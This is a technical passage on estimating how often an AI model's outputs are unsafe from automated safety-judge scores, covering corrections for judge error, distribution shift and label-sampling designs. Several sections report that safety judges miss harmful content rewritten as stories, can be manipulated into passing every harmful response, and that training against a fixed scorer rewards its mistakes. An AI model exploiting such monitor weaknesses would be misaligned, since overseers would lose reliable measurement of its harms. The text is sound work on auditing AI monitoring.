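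Dobi and colleagues add that experts reviewing their false positives usually find material close to the policy line and rarely find harmless content. A false-positive rate therefore depends on where the written definition draws that line, and reviewers who read the definition slightly differently could get a very different rate.

### Labelling the top band instead

There is a cheaper way to deal with the false positives. The analyst can label a random sample of the top band and estimate its purity, $u_t$. The share of the log that is both unsafe and in the top band is $u_t t$, and it is also $s\pi$, so

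$$\pi = \frac{u_t\,t}{s}.$$

For the example log, this is 0.98 × 0.5% / 0.49, or 1%. The false-positive rate no longer appears.

If 3 of 150 sampled outputs from the band are safe, its purity is between about 94% and 99.6%. With $s$ known, the unsafe rate is then between 0.96% and 1.02%. The 30,000 safe labels gave the same range because a random sample of about 30,000 outputs would include about 150 from the top band, and only those could be false positives, since the judge hadn't flagged the rest.

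*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, also avoids estimating a false-positive rate over the whole collection. About one report in a thousand contains such a case, and the paper argues that at this rate a corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. It therefore applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only to reports selected by a first step, where apparent cases are about a thousand times as common. From 174 hand-checked reports, it estimates a sensitivity of 99.9% among the selected reports. This figure doesn't account for cases the first step missed, so an analyst who wanted the rate over all reports would still have to estimate how many it missed.

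### The correction in a model audit

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the correction to audit 17 language models for authoritarian views. In the most realistic part of the audit, each model answered 1,000 writing requests on political issues, and a judge flagged responses that endorsed such views without enough criticism. The highest corrected rate was 7.7% (interval 4.8% to 14.1%), and one model's was 0.5% (interval 0 to 1.4%). The intervals account for chance variation in both the requests and the labelled responses.

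The team trained the judge, a version of Google's Gemma 4, on 80% of its 296 labelled responses. That left about 60 for measuring the judge's errors, roughly 40 of them not authoritarian. The labelled set contained many hard cases, so the team reweighted the results to match ordinary responses, and reported a sensitivity of 0.58 and a false-positive rate of 0.00.

The rounding matters because a false-positive rate of 0.3% would also round to 0.00, and it would produce about three flags in 1,000 harmless responses. If the false-positive rate is really near zero, a corrected figure of 0.5% also means that the judge flagged about three responses. Forty labels can't distinguish these cases, but reading the three flagged responses could. Even for the model with the highest rate, there would be only about 45 to read.

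In another part of the audit, models were asked to discuss statements from psychological questionnaires. The judges had a sensitivity of 0.38 and a false-positive rate of 0.03, so $J$ was 0.35. For EuroLLM 9B, the corrected rate was 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. Einwiller and colleagues were right to publish such wide intervals because a single corrected number would have looked much more certain than it was.

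### Tail sensitivity remains the hard part

Labels from the top band can't show how many unsafe outputs fall outside it. In the example log, 5,100 unsafe outputs are spread among the other 995,000, about one in 195. With 100 known unsafe examples, nearly all of the uncertainty about the unsafe rate comes from $s$. Measuring purity perfectly or using a larger log would hardly reduce that uncertainty. Labeling the top band also can't show whether the known examples are representative.

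*Catching One in Five* (2026) shows how rough a corrected rate can be when a judge misses most failures. The judge caught about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in agents that carry out transactions over several turns. Depending on the assumed specificity, the correction multiplied the judge's reported rate by roughly three to six. The paper treats the corrected rate as an order-of-magnitude estimate, partly because it measured sensitivity over patterns of failure but needed it for individual turns. Someone analyzing a log could easily make the same mistake by measuring sensitivity on whole conversations and applying it to a share of single outputs.

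In some cases the judge flagged no outputs. The estimated failure rate then cannot be positive, whatever sensitivity above zero is assumed, so the paper concludes that only independent human labels could put a limit on the number of failures.

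## When reliability at the extremes does not carry over to another log

A developer who has paid for human labels on one log will want to apply the results to next month's log or to a new model's log. But if the unsafe rate changes, the judge's sensitivity, false-positive rate and purity can't all stay the same, so the analyst has to decide which of them to carry over.

### Two ways for a log to change

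In *label shift*, the unsafe rate changes but the outputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose a new model refuses nine tenths, chosen at random, of the requests that used to lead to unsafe outputs. The remaining unsafe outputs are a random tenth of the old ones, so their scores have the same distribution. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate therefore stay the same under label shift.

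In *covariate shift*, the mix of content changes, but the chance that an output with given content is unsafe stays the same. Users might start asking for more fiction and less computer code. The *calibration curve*, which gives the share of outputs that are unsafe at each score, is then the natural thing to carry over. The example log has only three score bands, so its curve has three values: 98%, 4.4% and 0.1%.

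In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) link label shift and covariate shift to the direction of cause and effect. A disease causes symptoms, so an epidemic is label shift, which changes how many people are ill but not what the illness looks like. The words of a comment cause readers to find it toxic, so a change in what people write is covariate shift. Unsafe outputs seem closer to the toxicity case, because reviewers apply a written standard to a text. But a new model can change both the rate and the content, and a company that rewrites its policy also changes the true labels.

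### The same judge at a different rate

Under label shift, the odds that an output in the top band is unsafe are

$$\frac{\text{purity}}{1-\text{purity}} = \frac{s}{f}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $s$ is tail sensitivity and $f$ is the tail false-positive rate. In the example log, $s/f$ is about 4,850. With the same judge and the same cutoffs, a million outputs at other unsafe rates would look like this:

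| Unsafe rate | Outputs in top band | Purity of top band | Unsafe share of bottom band |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10% | 49,091 | 99.8% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 591 | 83% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 150 | 33% | 0.001% |

The judge makes about 100 mistakes at the top in each of the last three rows, but the number of unsafe outputs falls from row to row, so purity falls too. At 3.7 unsafe outputs per 100,000, the rate at which OpenAI's grader flagged self-harm, purity would be about 15%. High purity on one log therefore doesn't guarantee high purity on another with a lower unsafe rate, even if the judge hasn't changed. This problem is separate from the ceiling on equal-sized tails, since the cutoffs here are fixed.

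The Rogan–Gladen correction still works because it uses only $s$ and $f$. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when the rate changes, provided the judge's verdict depends only on the true label, and in the same way in both datasets. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the mix of labels in the calibration set while keeping the test set at about 51% positive. The correction still worked, but a method that calibrated continuous scores did not.

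Reusing the calibration curve greatly overestimates the unsafe rate when the true rate falls. For the log with a true rate of 0.1%, applying the old unsafe shares to the three bands gives an estimate of 0.56%. Most of the error comes from the middle band, where the old share of 4.4% is nearly ten times too high. A log with no unsafe outputs would get an estimate of 0.51%.

Something similar seems to happen in real data. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many records in a table match a criterion. When the system used a single calibration for every criterion, its estimates were nearly unbiased on average across records. But for criteria that matched fewer than 1% of records, the estimated counts added up to 2.26 times the true total, and for criteria that matched more than 20%, they added up to 0.90 times the true total. *SignalCount* doesn't attribute all of this to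 label shift, and the standard adjustment for label shift overcorrected in both directions.

### A different mix of content

Wu and Resnick explain why the calibration curve may change even under covariate shift. Two kinds of content can receive the same score but be unsafe at different rates, so if one kind becomes more common, the unsafe share at that score changes.

Suppose the 100 safe outputs in the example log's top band are all film scripts in which a character makes threats, and the 4,900 unsafe ones are real threats. The next log has ten times as many of these scripts and is otherwise the same. The scripts are still safe and the true unsafe rate is still 1%, but the top band now contains 5,900 outputs, of which only 83% are unsafe. The old calibration curve gives an estimate of 1.09%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives 1.18%.

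*Multicalibration* is meant to deal with this. It requires a model to be calibrated within each of a chosen collection of groups as well as over the whole log. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives a formal definition. In the film-script example, a multicalibrated model with scripts as one of its groups would give scripts in the top band a probability of 0 and real threats a probability of 1. Its estimate of the new log's rate would then be correct however many scripts the log contained.

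To see why this works more generally, write $p(X)$ for the predicted probability that an output with content $X$ is unsafe, and $w(X)$ for how much more common that content is in the new log than in the old one. Under covariate shift, the average prediction over the new log differs from the true rate by

$$E_{\text{old}}\big[\,w(X)\,(p(X)-Y)\,\big].$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for safe ones, and the average is over the old log. If $w$ is the same for all outputs that share a group and a prediction, the errors cancel within each such set, and the expression is zero. The analyst needs to know in advance which groups might become more or less common, but not $w$ itself. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that the property itself can also carry over to a new population under covariate shift.

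*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies multicalibration to estimating rates. It shows that corrections with fixed error rates fail under covariate shift and that multicalibration is enough for an unbiased estimate. In the paper's simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimator's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also reduced bias substantially in two real applications, one estimating employment across US states and the other using a language model to classify political texts from four countries.

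The labels have to cover the right groups, though. Linder and colleagues stress that calibration data should span the main ways the populations may differ, which is hard to arrange at the extremes. A random sample of 150 outputs from the example log's top band would contain about three film scripts, too few to calibrate as a group, and an analyst who hadn't thought of scripts wouldn't define the group. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to judges that choose the better of two answers, and reports less bias and better performance on five datasets. These results are encouraging, but neither verdict is rare in those tasks.

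### Telling the two shifts apart

The choice of what to assume is stable between datasets often matters more than the sample size. Wu and Resnick simulated datasets of 20,000 items and calibrated a strong and a weak classifier on up to 2,000 labels from the first dataset. They then estimated the share of positives in a second dataset, once assuming that the distribution of scores within each class was stable and once assuming that the calibration curve was stable.

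| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Assuming stable scores within classes | Assuming a stable curve |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Scores within classes | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within classes | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The right assumption gave a good estimate even with a weak classifier, and a strong classifier limited the error from the wrong assumption. A strong classifier helps less when the outcome is rare. The judge in the example log is strong by most standards, yet the two assumptions gave estimates of 0.1% and 0.56% for the same log.

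The scores may not be enough to tell which assumption is right. Suppose the developer in the example releases a new model and the top band shrinks from 5,000 outputs to about 590. Unsafe outputs of every kind may have become ten times rarer, which is the label shift described above. Or the new model may refuse nine tenths of the requests that used to put unsafe outputs in the top band, and otherwise be no safer than before.

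| | Every kind became rarer | Only the obvious kind became rarer |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Unsafe outputs | 1,000 | 5,590 |
| True rate | 0.10% | 0.56% |
| Top band | 591 | 590 |
| Purity of top band | 83% | 83% |
| Estimate with old error rates | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Estimate with old calibration curve | 0.56% | 0.57% |

Each method is accurate for one log and off by a factor of more than five for the other. Human labels for the whole top band wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the band's purity is the same in both. The middle band would have about 92,000 outputs in the first case and 95,000 in the second, but a small change in ordinary traffic could easily produce that difference. The second case seems quite likely in practice, since obvious violations are presumably the easiest for a developer to find and train away.

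Wu and Resnick found the same ambiguity with real comments. They used Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, to estimate the weekly share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in 2022. They calibrated it with roughly 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, each labelled by five people. For late 2022, they estimated that Twitter was less toxic than Reddit if they assumed that the distribution of scores within each class had not changed since August 2021, but more toxic if they assumed that the calibration curve had not changed. The two methods' estimates differed by much more than the sampling error.

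To choose between the assumptions, an analyst can repeat the estimate with a second, independent classifier and prefer the assumption under which the two estimates agree. The analyst can also label a sample from a later dataset and check which assumption held.

Monitoring the scores takes less work but is less informative. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a method that raises an alarm when the distribution of a safety classifier's scores changes, then reweights the old calibration data to match the new inputs. The reweighting often failed in the paper's tests. The paper also cites a finding that small changes in how a text is represented can ruin some safety classifiers' accuracy while their confidence remains high. The extreme scores from such a classifier would look as trustworthy as before.

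Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no method can guarantee calibration from old labels and new unlabelled data without assumptions about how the new labels relate to the new inputs and scores. Some pairs of new datasets look identical without their labels, and any method has a calibration error of at least 25 percentage points on one of the two. In their experiments, mostly with small judges on tasks such as mathematics and summarisation, a one-parameter correction fitted to 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for a correction fitted to the old task. But 16 random outputs from the example log would usually include no unsafe ones.

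### A falling count without an improvement

If a judge's error rates are the same on two logs, comparing its results at least correctly identifies which log has the higher unsafe-output rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that the measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by $s-f$, which is about half at the example log's upper cutoff.

Suppose instead that a new model produces as many unsafe outputs as the old one, but subtler ones, so that tail sensitivity drops from 49% to 25%. The top band now holds 2,500 unsafe outputs and 100 safe ones. Its count has fallen from 5,000 to 2,600, so a chart of the top band's share would make the problem appear to have almost halved, although the true rate is still 1%. The true rate could rise to 1.96% before the count returned to 5,000.

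The usual safeguards wouldn't catch this. The new top band is 96% pure, so a purity check would find little wrong with it. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives 0.51%. In general, if sensitivity has changed by $\Delta s$ and the false-positive rate by $\Delta f$, a correction that uses the old values $s$ and $f$ is off by

$$\frac{\pi\,\Delta s + (1-\pi)\,\Delta f}{s-f},$$

where $\pi$ is the new log's true rate. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives this for judges that compare two versions of an AI agent. A change in the false-positive rate can be far smaller and still matter. In the example log, an increase from 0.01% to 0.11% would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate.

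Li's experiments suggest that such changes are common. Three judges reviewed code patches that 35 publicly submitted configurations of a coding agent had written for the same 250 software issues. Li checked the judges' verdicts against software tests. The judges accepted many patches that failed the tests, but the share varied widely across configurations. For GPT-6 Sol, the strictest judge, it ranged from 2% to 69%.

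More capable agents wrote more convincing failed patches. On the same issues, the judges wrongly accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the worse half. Using the previous version's error rates to correct each new version raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Fiedler found the same danger when two different models shared a calibration set.

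Li's study is about working code, not safety, and it doesn't establish that capability itself caused the errors. But the same problem could affect anyone who uses a fixed judge to track successive models. If better models' unsafe outputs are also harder to recognise, tail sensitivity will fall with each release, and the top count will make the models look safer than they are.

The judge may change as well. Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective API began giving many comments much lower scores in May 2022. Two of their three estimates of toxicity immediately fell sharply, though people probably didn't suddenly become politer on all three platforms. The third estimate, which used a calibration curve, was much steadier because they had rescored their labelled comments with the new version and fitted a new curve.

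Even the judge's instructions need to stay fixed. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve wordings of one judge's prompt. *ASSERT* (2026), which studies how measurement choices affect audits for several kinds of unsafe behaviour, found that switching to another judge changed the rate most consistently.

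A developer can detect changes in the judge by having it regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled outputs. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) used this method to detect an unannounced model update in all 60 test runs, without attributing the change to the product in any of them. But because the labelled outputs never change, the method can't detect when a new model's outputs are harder to judge.

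### How much safety judges' errors vary

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing style alone affects safety judges. They took 100 model responses that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. A human annotator who couldn't see the original labels gave the rewritten responses the same label at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had almost never changed whether a response was harmful.

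Storytelling caused the most trouble. These are the shares of harmful responses that each judge missed:

| Judge | Original | Rewritten as a story |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% |

HarmBench's increase of 24 percentage points is 12 more misses out of 50 harmful responses, so the exact figures are uncertain. The three judges that missed more harmful responses also wrongly flagged fewer safe ones, which suggests that the style made them more likely to classify any response as safe. Bullet points made little difference. Eiras and colleagues used the judges' ordinary verdicts, not their extreme scores, but a style that has this effect on harmful text would probably move some outputs out of the top band too. They also found that deliberate manipulation could make some judges classify every harmful response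 as safe.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studies harder conditions, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model, and the attack method, target model and kind of harmful request all vary. The team used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with four open-weight models and five ways of eliciting an answer, including simply asking. One judge, StrongREJECT, scored the outputs from 0 to 1, and people labelled 6,642 of those that scored above 0.5.

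Only 1,437 of these flagged outputs, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts are clear.) Four other judges then classified the outputs. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, many did little better than guessing. When the models were asked directly, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model. Moving the cutoff wouldn't have made the judges reliable. For outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC of one of them, JailJudge, was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

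Every labelled output had already received a high score from another judge, so the easy cases, such as plain refusals, were mostly gone. The results therefore don't show that safety judges are no better than a coin flip in general. The study also can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed. All the judges are now fairly old, and a cutoff of 0.5 is far from an extreme band. But the 22% directly measures how often a judge's flags were right on outputs from attacks, and a tail-only estimator would need that share to be close to 100%. A top band that is pure in ordinary traffic may not be pure in a red-teaming log.

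### Outputs chosen for their scores

The flags in that study were unreliable partly because of how testers collect outputs. Some attacks produce many candidates and keep those that a judge scores highest. This selects both harmful outputs and harmless ones that the judge wrongly scored high.

In the example log, a safe output has about a 1 in 9,900 chance of landing in the top band. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 outputs for each request from a model that never produces anything unsafe, and keeps only the highest-scoring one. If the judge's mistakes are independent, about 64% of the kept outputs will be in the top band, and the band's purity will be zero. In ordinary traffic from the same model, only 0.01% of outputs would be in that band.

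*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this in practice. Human ratings of harmfulness did not rise consistently as attacks kept optimising their prompts. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the team multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct.

Training a model on a judge's scores has a similar effect, because it rewards whatever raises the score, including the judge's mistakes. As Jiapeng Li notes, earlier research found that if developers keep optimising a model against a fixed automated scorer, true quality eventually falls while the score keeps rising. Another study found that training on human feedback can make human evaluators more likely to approve the model's wrong answers.

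Developers of deployed models usually lower the judge's scores, which leaves behind the unsafe outputs that the judge misses. Suppose the developer of the example log uses the judge as a filter to block every output in the top band. The filter helps, leaving only 5,100 unsafe outputs among 995,000, a rate of 0.51%. But the top band is now empty, so a tail-only estimate would be zero with or without a correction, as it was for the judge in *Catching One in Five* when it flagged nothing. If the developer also blocks the middle band, the rate falls to 0.1%, and the judge scores all 900 remaining unsafe outputs as safe.

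Using one judge for filtering or training and another for measurement should help, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. Three of them were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on outputs that all the other judges had misclassified.

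## Labelling a random sample from every range of scores

Most of the estimates so far depend on a quantity measured elsewhere, such as tail sensitivity on an older log. An analyst who can pay for human labels can avoid this by using the scores only to choose which outputs people read. If every output has a known, nonzero chance of being selected, the analyst can weight each label by the inverse of that chance. The estimate will then be right on average however bad the judge is, though a bad judge will make it less precise.

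### Sampling each band separately

The simplest version is *stratified sampling*. People label a random sample from each band, and the analyst combines the sample shares $\hat u_t$, $\hat u_m$ and $\hat u_b$:

$$\hat\pi = t\,\hat u_t + m\,\hat u_m + b\,\hat u_b.$$

This is the earlier formula for the unsafe rate, with sample shares in place of the unknown ones. The analyst knows $t$, $m$ and $b$ exactly, and each sample share is right on average for its band, so the total is too. With $n_t$, $n_m$ and $n_b$ labels, its variance is about

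$$\frac{t^2 u_t(1-u_t)}{n_t} + \frac{m^2 u_m(1-u_m)}{n_m} + \frac{b^2 u_b(1-u_b)}{n_b}.$$

For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is lowest when each band's labels are proportional to its share of the log times $\sqrt{u(1-u)}$, where $u$ is its unsafe share. Survey statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. Here are four ways to spend 1,000 labels on the example log, with standard errors in percentage points:

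| How the labels are divided | Top | Middle | Bottom | Unsafe outputs found | Standard error |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Simple random sample (on average) | 5 | 95 | 900 | 10 | 0.31 |
| In proportion to band size | 5 | 95 | 900 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Best split | 14 | 401 | 584 | 32 | 0.15 |
| In proportion to unsafe outputs | 490 | 420 | 90 | 499 | 0.31 |

A simple random sample would need about 4,200 labels to match the best split. The top band gets only 14 labels because it is small and its outputs are nearly all unsafe. The bottom band gets more than half of the labels because it is so large that a small error in its unsafe share changes the total a lot.

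The plan in the last row divides labels in proportion to each band's number of unsafe outputs. It finds 499 unsafe outputs, but its standard error is no better than that of a simple random sample, because it leaves 90 labels for a band of 900,000 outputs. Dividing labels this way always gives the same variance as simple random sampling.

The best split depends on the unsafe shares the sample is meant to measure, so an analyst has to guess them. The guess can be quite poor. An analyst who thought the bottom band was ten times safer than it is would give it 308 labels, and the standard error would be 0.18.

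### Why every output needs a chance of selection

The chances can also differ from output to output. Write $p_i$ for the chance that output $i$ enters the sample and $Y_i$ for its true label, 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe. The *inverse-probability* estimator is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{Y_i}{p_i}.$$

An unsafe output with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 unsafe outputs if selected. If the chance of selection is $p_i$, an unsafe output contributes $p_i \times 1/p_i = 1$ on average, as it should. Stratified sampling is a special case of this weighting. Under the best split, a bottom-band output has a 584 in 900,000 chance of selection, so an unsafe one counts as about 1,541.

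If $p_i$ is zero, output $i$ never enters the sample, and weighting the other outputs can't make up for its absence without an assumption about how they resemble it. If people label only the two extreme bands of the example log, the weighted estimate averages 0.58%, which is the lower bound found earlier. Even labelling every output in both bands wouldn't narrow the wide bounds, because the middle would still be unlabelled.

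Giving every output a tiny chance of being labelled is enough to make the estimate right on average, but not to make it useful. Suppose the bottom band gets ten labels. In 99% of samples, all ten outputs are safe and the estimate is about 0.91%. In the other 1%, one output is unsafe, counts as 90,000 unsafe outputs, and raises the estimate to about 9.9%. The estimates average 1%, but nearly every analyst would report 0.91% and find nothing unsafe in the bottom band.

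### Intervals when the bottom sample contains nothing unsafe

The best split has a milder version of the same problem. Its 584 labels from the bottom band include 0.58 unsafe outputs on average, and 56% of such samples include none. For those samples, the band's estimated unsafe rate is zero, and the usual variance formula gives that estimate a variance of zero. As a result, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only about 90% of the time, and it is nearly always too low when it misses.

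*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023) recommends the textbook interval when every sample is moderate to large, and notes that statisticians have developed specialised intervals for small ones. Whether a sample of 584 is large enough depends more on the number of unsafe outputs in it than on its size.

A simple alternative is to calculate an exact binomial interval for each band and add up the limits. If each interval has 98.3% confidence, all three hold together at least 95% of the time. Suppose 14 of 14 sampled outputs are unsafe in the top band, 18 of 401 in the middle and none of 584 in the bottom. The combined interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.0%, and more than half of its width comes from the bottom band. A simple random sample with ten unsafe outputs in 1,000 has an exact interval of 0.5% to 1.8%, so this method loses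 all the precision gained by stratifying. A sharper method or more labels would recover some of it. With 10,000 labels, the bottom sample would contain about six unsafe outputs, and the textbook interval would be much more reliable.

### Using the judge's confidence to divide the labels

An analyst could guess the best split of labels from the judge's own scores, giving few to bands where the judge is nearly certain. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers that people had already labelled. They divided each system's answers into ten bands by score, hid the labels, and revealed only those that each method selected, up to 250. They then compared each method's estimate with the true average.

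Using the judge's confidence to divide the labels gave a lower mean squared error than dividing them in proportion to group size for 13 of the 19 systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave the top group scores close to 1, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five, but people had approved only 77% of its answers. A tail-only estimator would have included that 23% error in its result. Here the judge's error only made the estimate less precise, because the top group still got some labels.

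Liu and colleagues recommend that analysts with no earlier labels divide the scores into five to ten groups and allocate labels in proportion to each group's size. On the example log, this safer choice has a standard error of 0.22 instead of 0.15.

If a first batch of labels determines how many more labels each group gets, simply averaging all the labels in a group can bias the estimate. Ordinary 95% intervals built this way contained the true value only 75 to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Combining the labels another way removed the bias, but the intervals were still too narrow because the estimated variance was right on average but usually too low. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) also reports intervals that missed the true value far too often when labels were chosen adaptively for rare events.

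### Pinterest's daily measurements

For years, online platforms have measured rare violations by giving some items a higher chance of being sampled than others. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube did this for videos that break its rules. By the post's rule of thumb, keeping the relative error below 20% takes about 100 positive labels, which would require about 10,000 random labels in the example log.

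Pinterest's system gives every item its own chance of selection. Since Dobi and colleagues want the share of views that went to violating content, an item with many views matters more. Each item $j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is its number of views that day and $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set how much views and risk matter, and both are 1 in production. The small constant $\epsilon$ is a floor that keeps even an item with almost no apparent risk eligible. Items without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median. On each draw, an item's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, $p_j = w_j/\sum_k w_k$.

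After $m$ draws, the estimated share of views is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_i Y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_i/p_i}.$$

This is a ratio form of the 1943 Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. With Pinterest's settings, the view counts cancel, so each sampled item counts in proportion to $1/(s_i+\epsilon)$. A violation with a risk score of 0.01 counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

To calculate a 95% interval, the team first computes a weighted residual $e_i = C_i(Y_i - \hat\theta)/p_i$ for each draw. The spread of these residuals gives a standard error, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The team also resamples the day's draws many times, which helps identify days when a few heavily weighted items dominate the estimate.

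In Pinterest's simulation, 0.5% of 300,000 items were violations and the budget was 10,000 labels. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%. Raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. The last row of the table above shows a milder form of the same mistake.

The best exponent depends on how the scores relate to the probability of a violation. In the simulation, non-violating items had an average score of 0.2, so the scores greatly overstated the risk of ordinary items, which kept those items in the sample. If the scores for the example log were perfectly calibrated probabilities, $\gamma = 1$ would reproduce the last row of the table, with no gain. Using the square root of the scores ($\gamma = 1/2$) would give a standard error of 0.17.

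Dobi and colleagues also made the simulated risk score worse while keeping the labels fixed. The intervals became 27% wider with moderate damage and 63% wider with severe damage, but the bias was at most 0.3% of the true rate. In production, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the team can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5 to 6.5% in the rate.

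### Who labels Pinterest's sample

People couldn't label that many items every day, so a multimodal language model labels them, using the item, the written policy and an optimised prompt. Before Pinterest launches a measurement, the team compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers and with a set labelled by policy experts. After launch, people keep checking a random part of each day's sample. That part comes from the same weighted draw, because the model may make more mistakes on popular or risky items, and a convenient test set wouldn't show this.

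On two policies, the team compared the majority vote of three language models with the labels of a single trained reviewer. The models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.8 points lower than the reviewer's on one policy and 0.6 points lower on the other.

Sampling weights do not correct wrong labels. At a true rate of 0.1%, the 0.1% false-positive rate mentioned earlier would still nearly double the measured rate. The team therefore designs its prompts to minimise false positives first, while keeping recall acceptable.

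### Combining groups with unequal chances

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine stratified sampling with importance sampling. They divide the data into groups and draw from each in proportion to its size, but within a group they favour items with riskier scores. They then weight each label by the inverse of the item's chance of being drawn within its group, and average the group estimates in proportion to group size. The method still requires every item to have a nonzero chance of being drawn.

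They measured how often a classifier was wrong, which raises the same statistical problem as an unsafe rate. The last three columns show how many times smaller the mean squared error was than with simple random sampling:

| Data | True error rate | Labels | Groups only | Unequal chances only | Both |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| MNIST (images of digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
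| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |

MNIST is the closest to the example log, with an error rate of almost 1%. With 100 labels, the combined method's typical error was about 0.33 percentage points, compared with about 1.0 for simple random sampling. The combined method's error fell to 0.15 with 500 labels and 0.09 with 1,400. On the breast cancer data, sampling with unequal chances alone did slightly worse than simple random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the classifier's mistakes. Adding grouping fixed this problem.

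The combined method isn't always the best. On another dataset of digits with 80 labels, unequal sampling chances alone reduced the error by a factor of 3.44, while the combined method reduced it by a factor of 2.20. The table shows selected settings from a larger set, so an analyst who has to choose the groups and weights without labels may gain less.

### Correcting the judge's total

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a random labelled sample differently. The analyst starts with the judge's own estimate for the whole log and subtracts its average error in the sample. For a judge that gives a verdict $\hat Y$ of 1 or 0, with a flagged share $\hat q$ over the log and $n$ human labels, the estimate is

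$$\hat\pi = \hat q - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

In the example log, treating the top band as flagged gives $\hat q$ = 0.5%. In a random sample, on average, 0.51% of outputs are unsafe ones the judge misses and 0.01% are safe ones it wrongly flags. The correction therefore adds an average of 0.5 percentage points, and the estimate averages 1%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance. For a very large log, it is the share of wrong verdicts minus the square of the judge's bias, all divided by the number of labels, $n$. The judge gives wrong verdicts on about 0.52% of the example log, so 1,000 labels give a standard error of 0.23 percentage points. With the same labels, the standard error is about 0.31 points if the analyst only counts the unsafe outputs and about 0.33 points with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

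A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore multiplies the judge's verdicts by a number $\lambda$ chosen from the data. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the verdicts from the estimate. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, extend this by giving each score group its own $\lambda$ and correction. The analyst can sample each group at any rate above zero.

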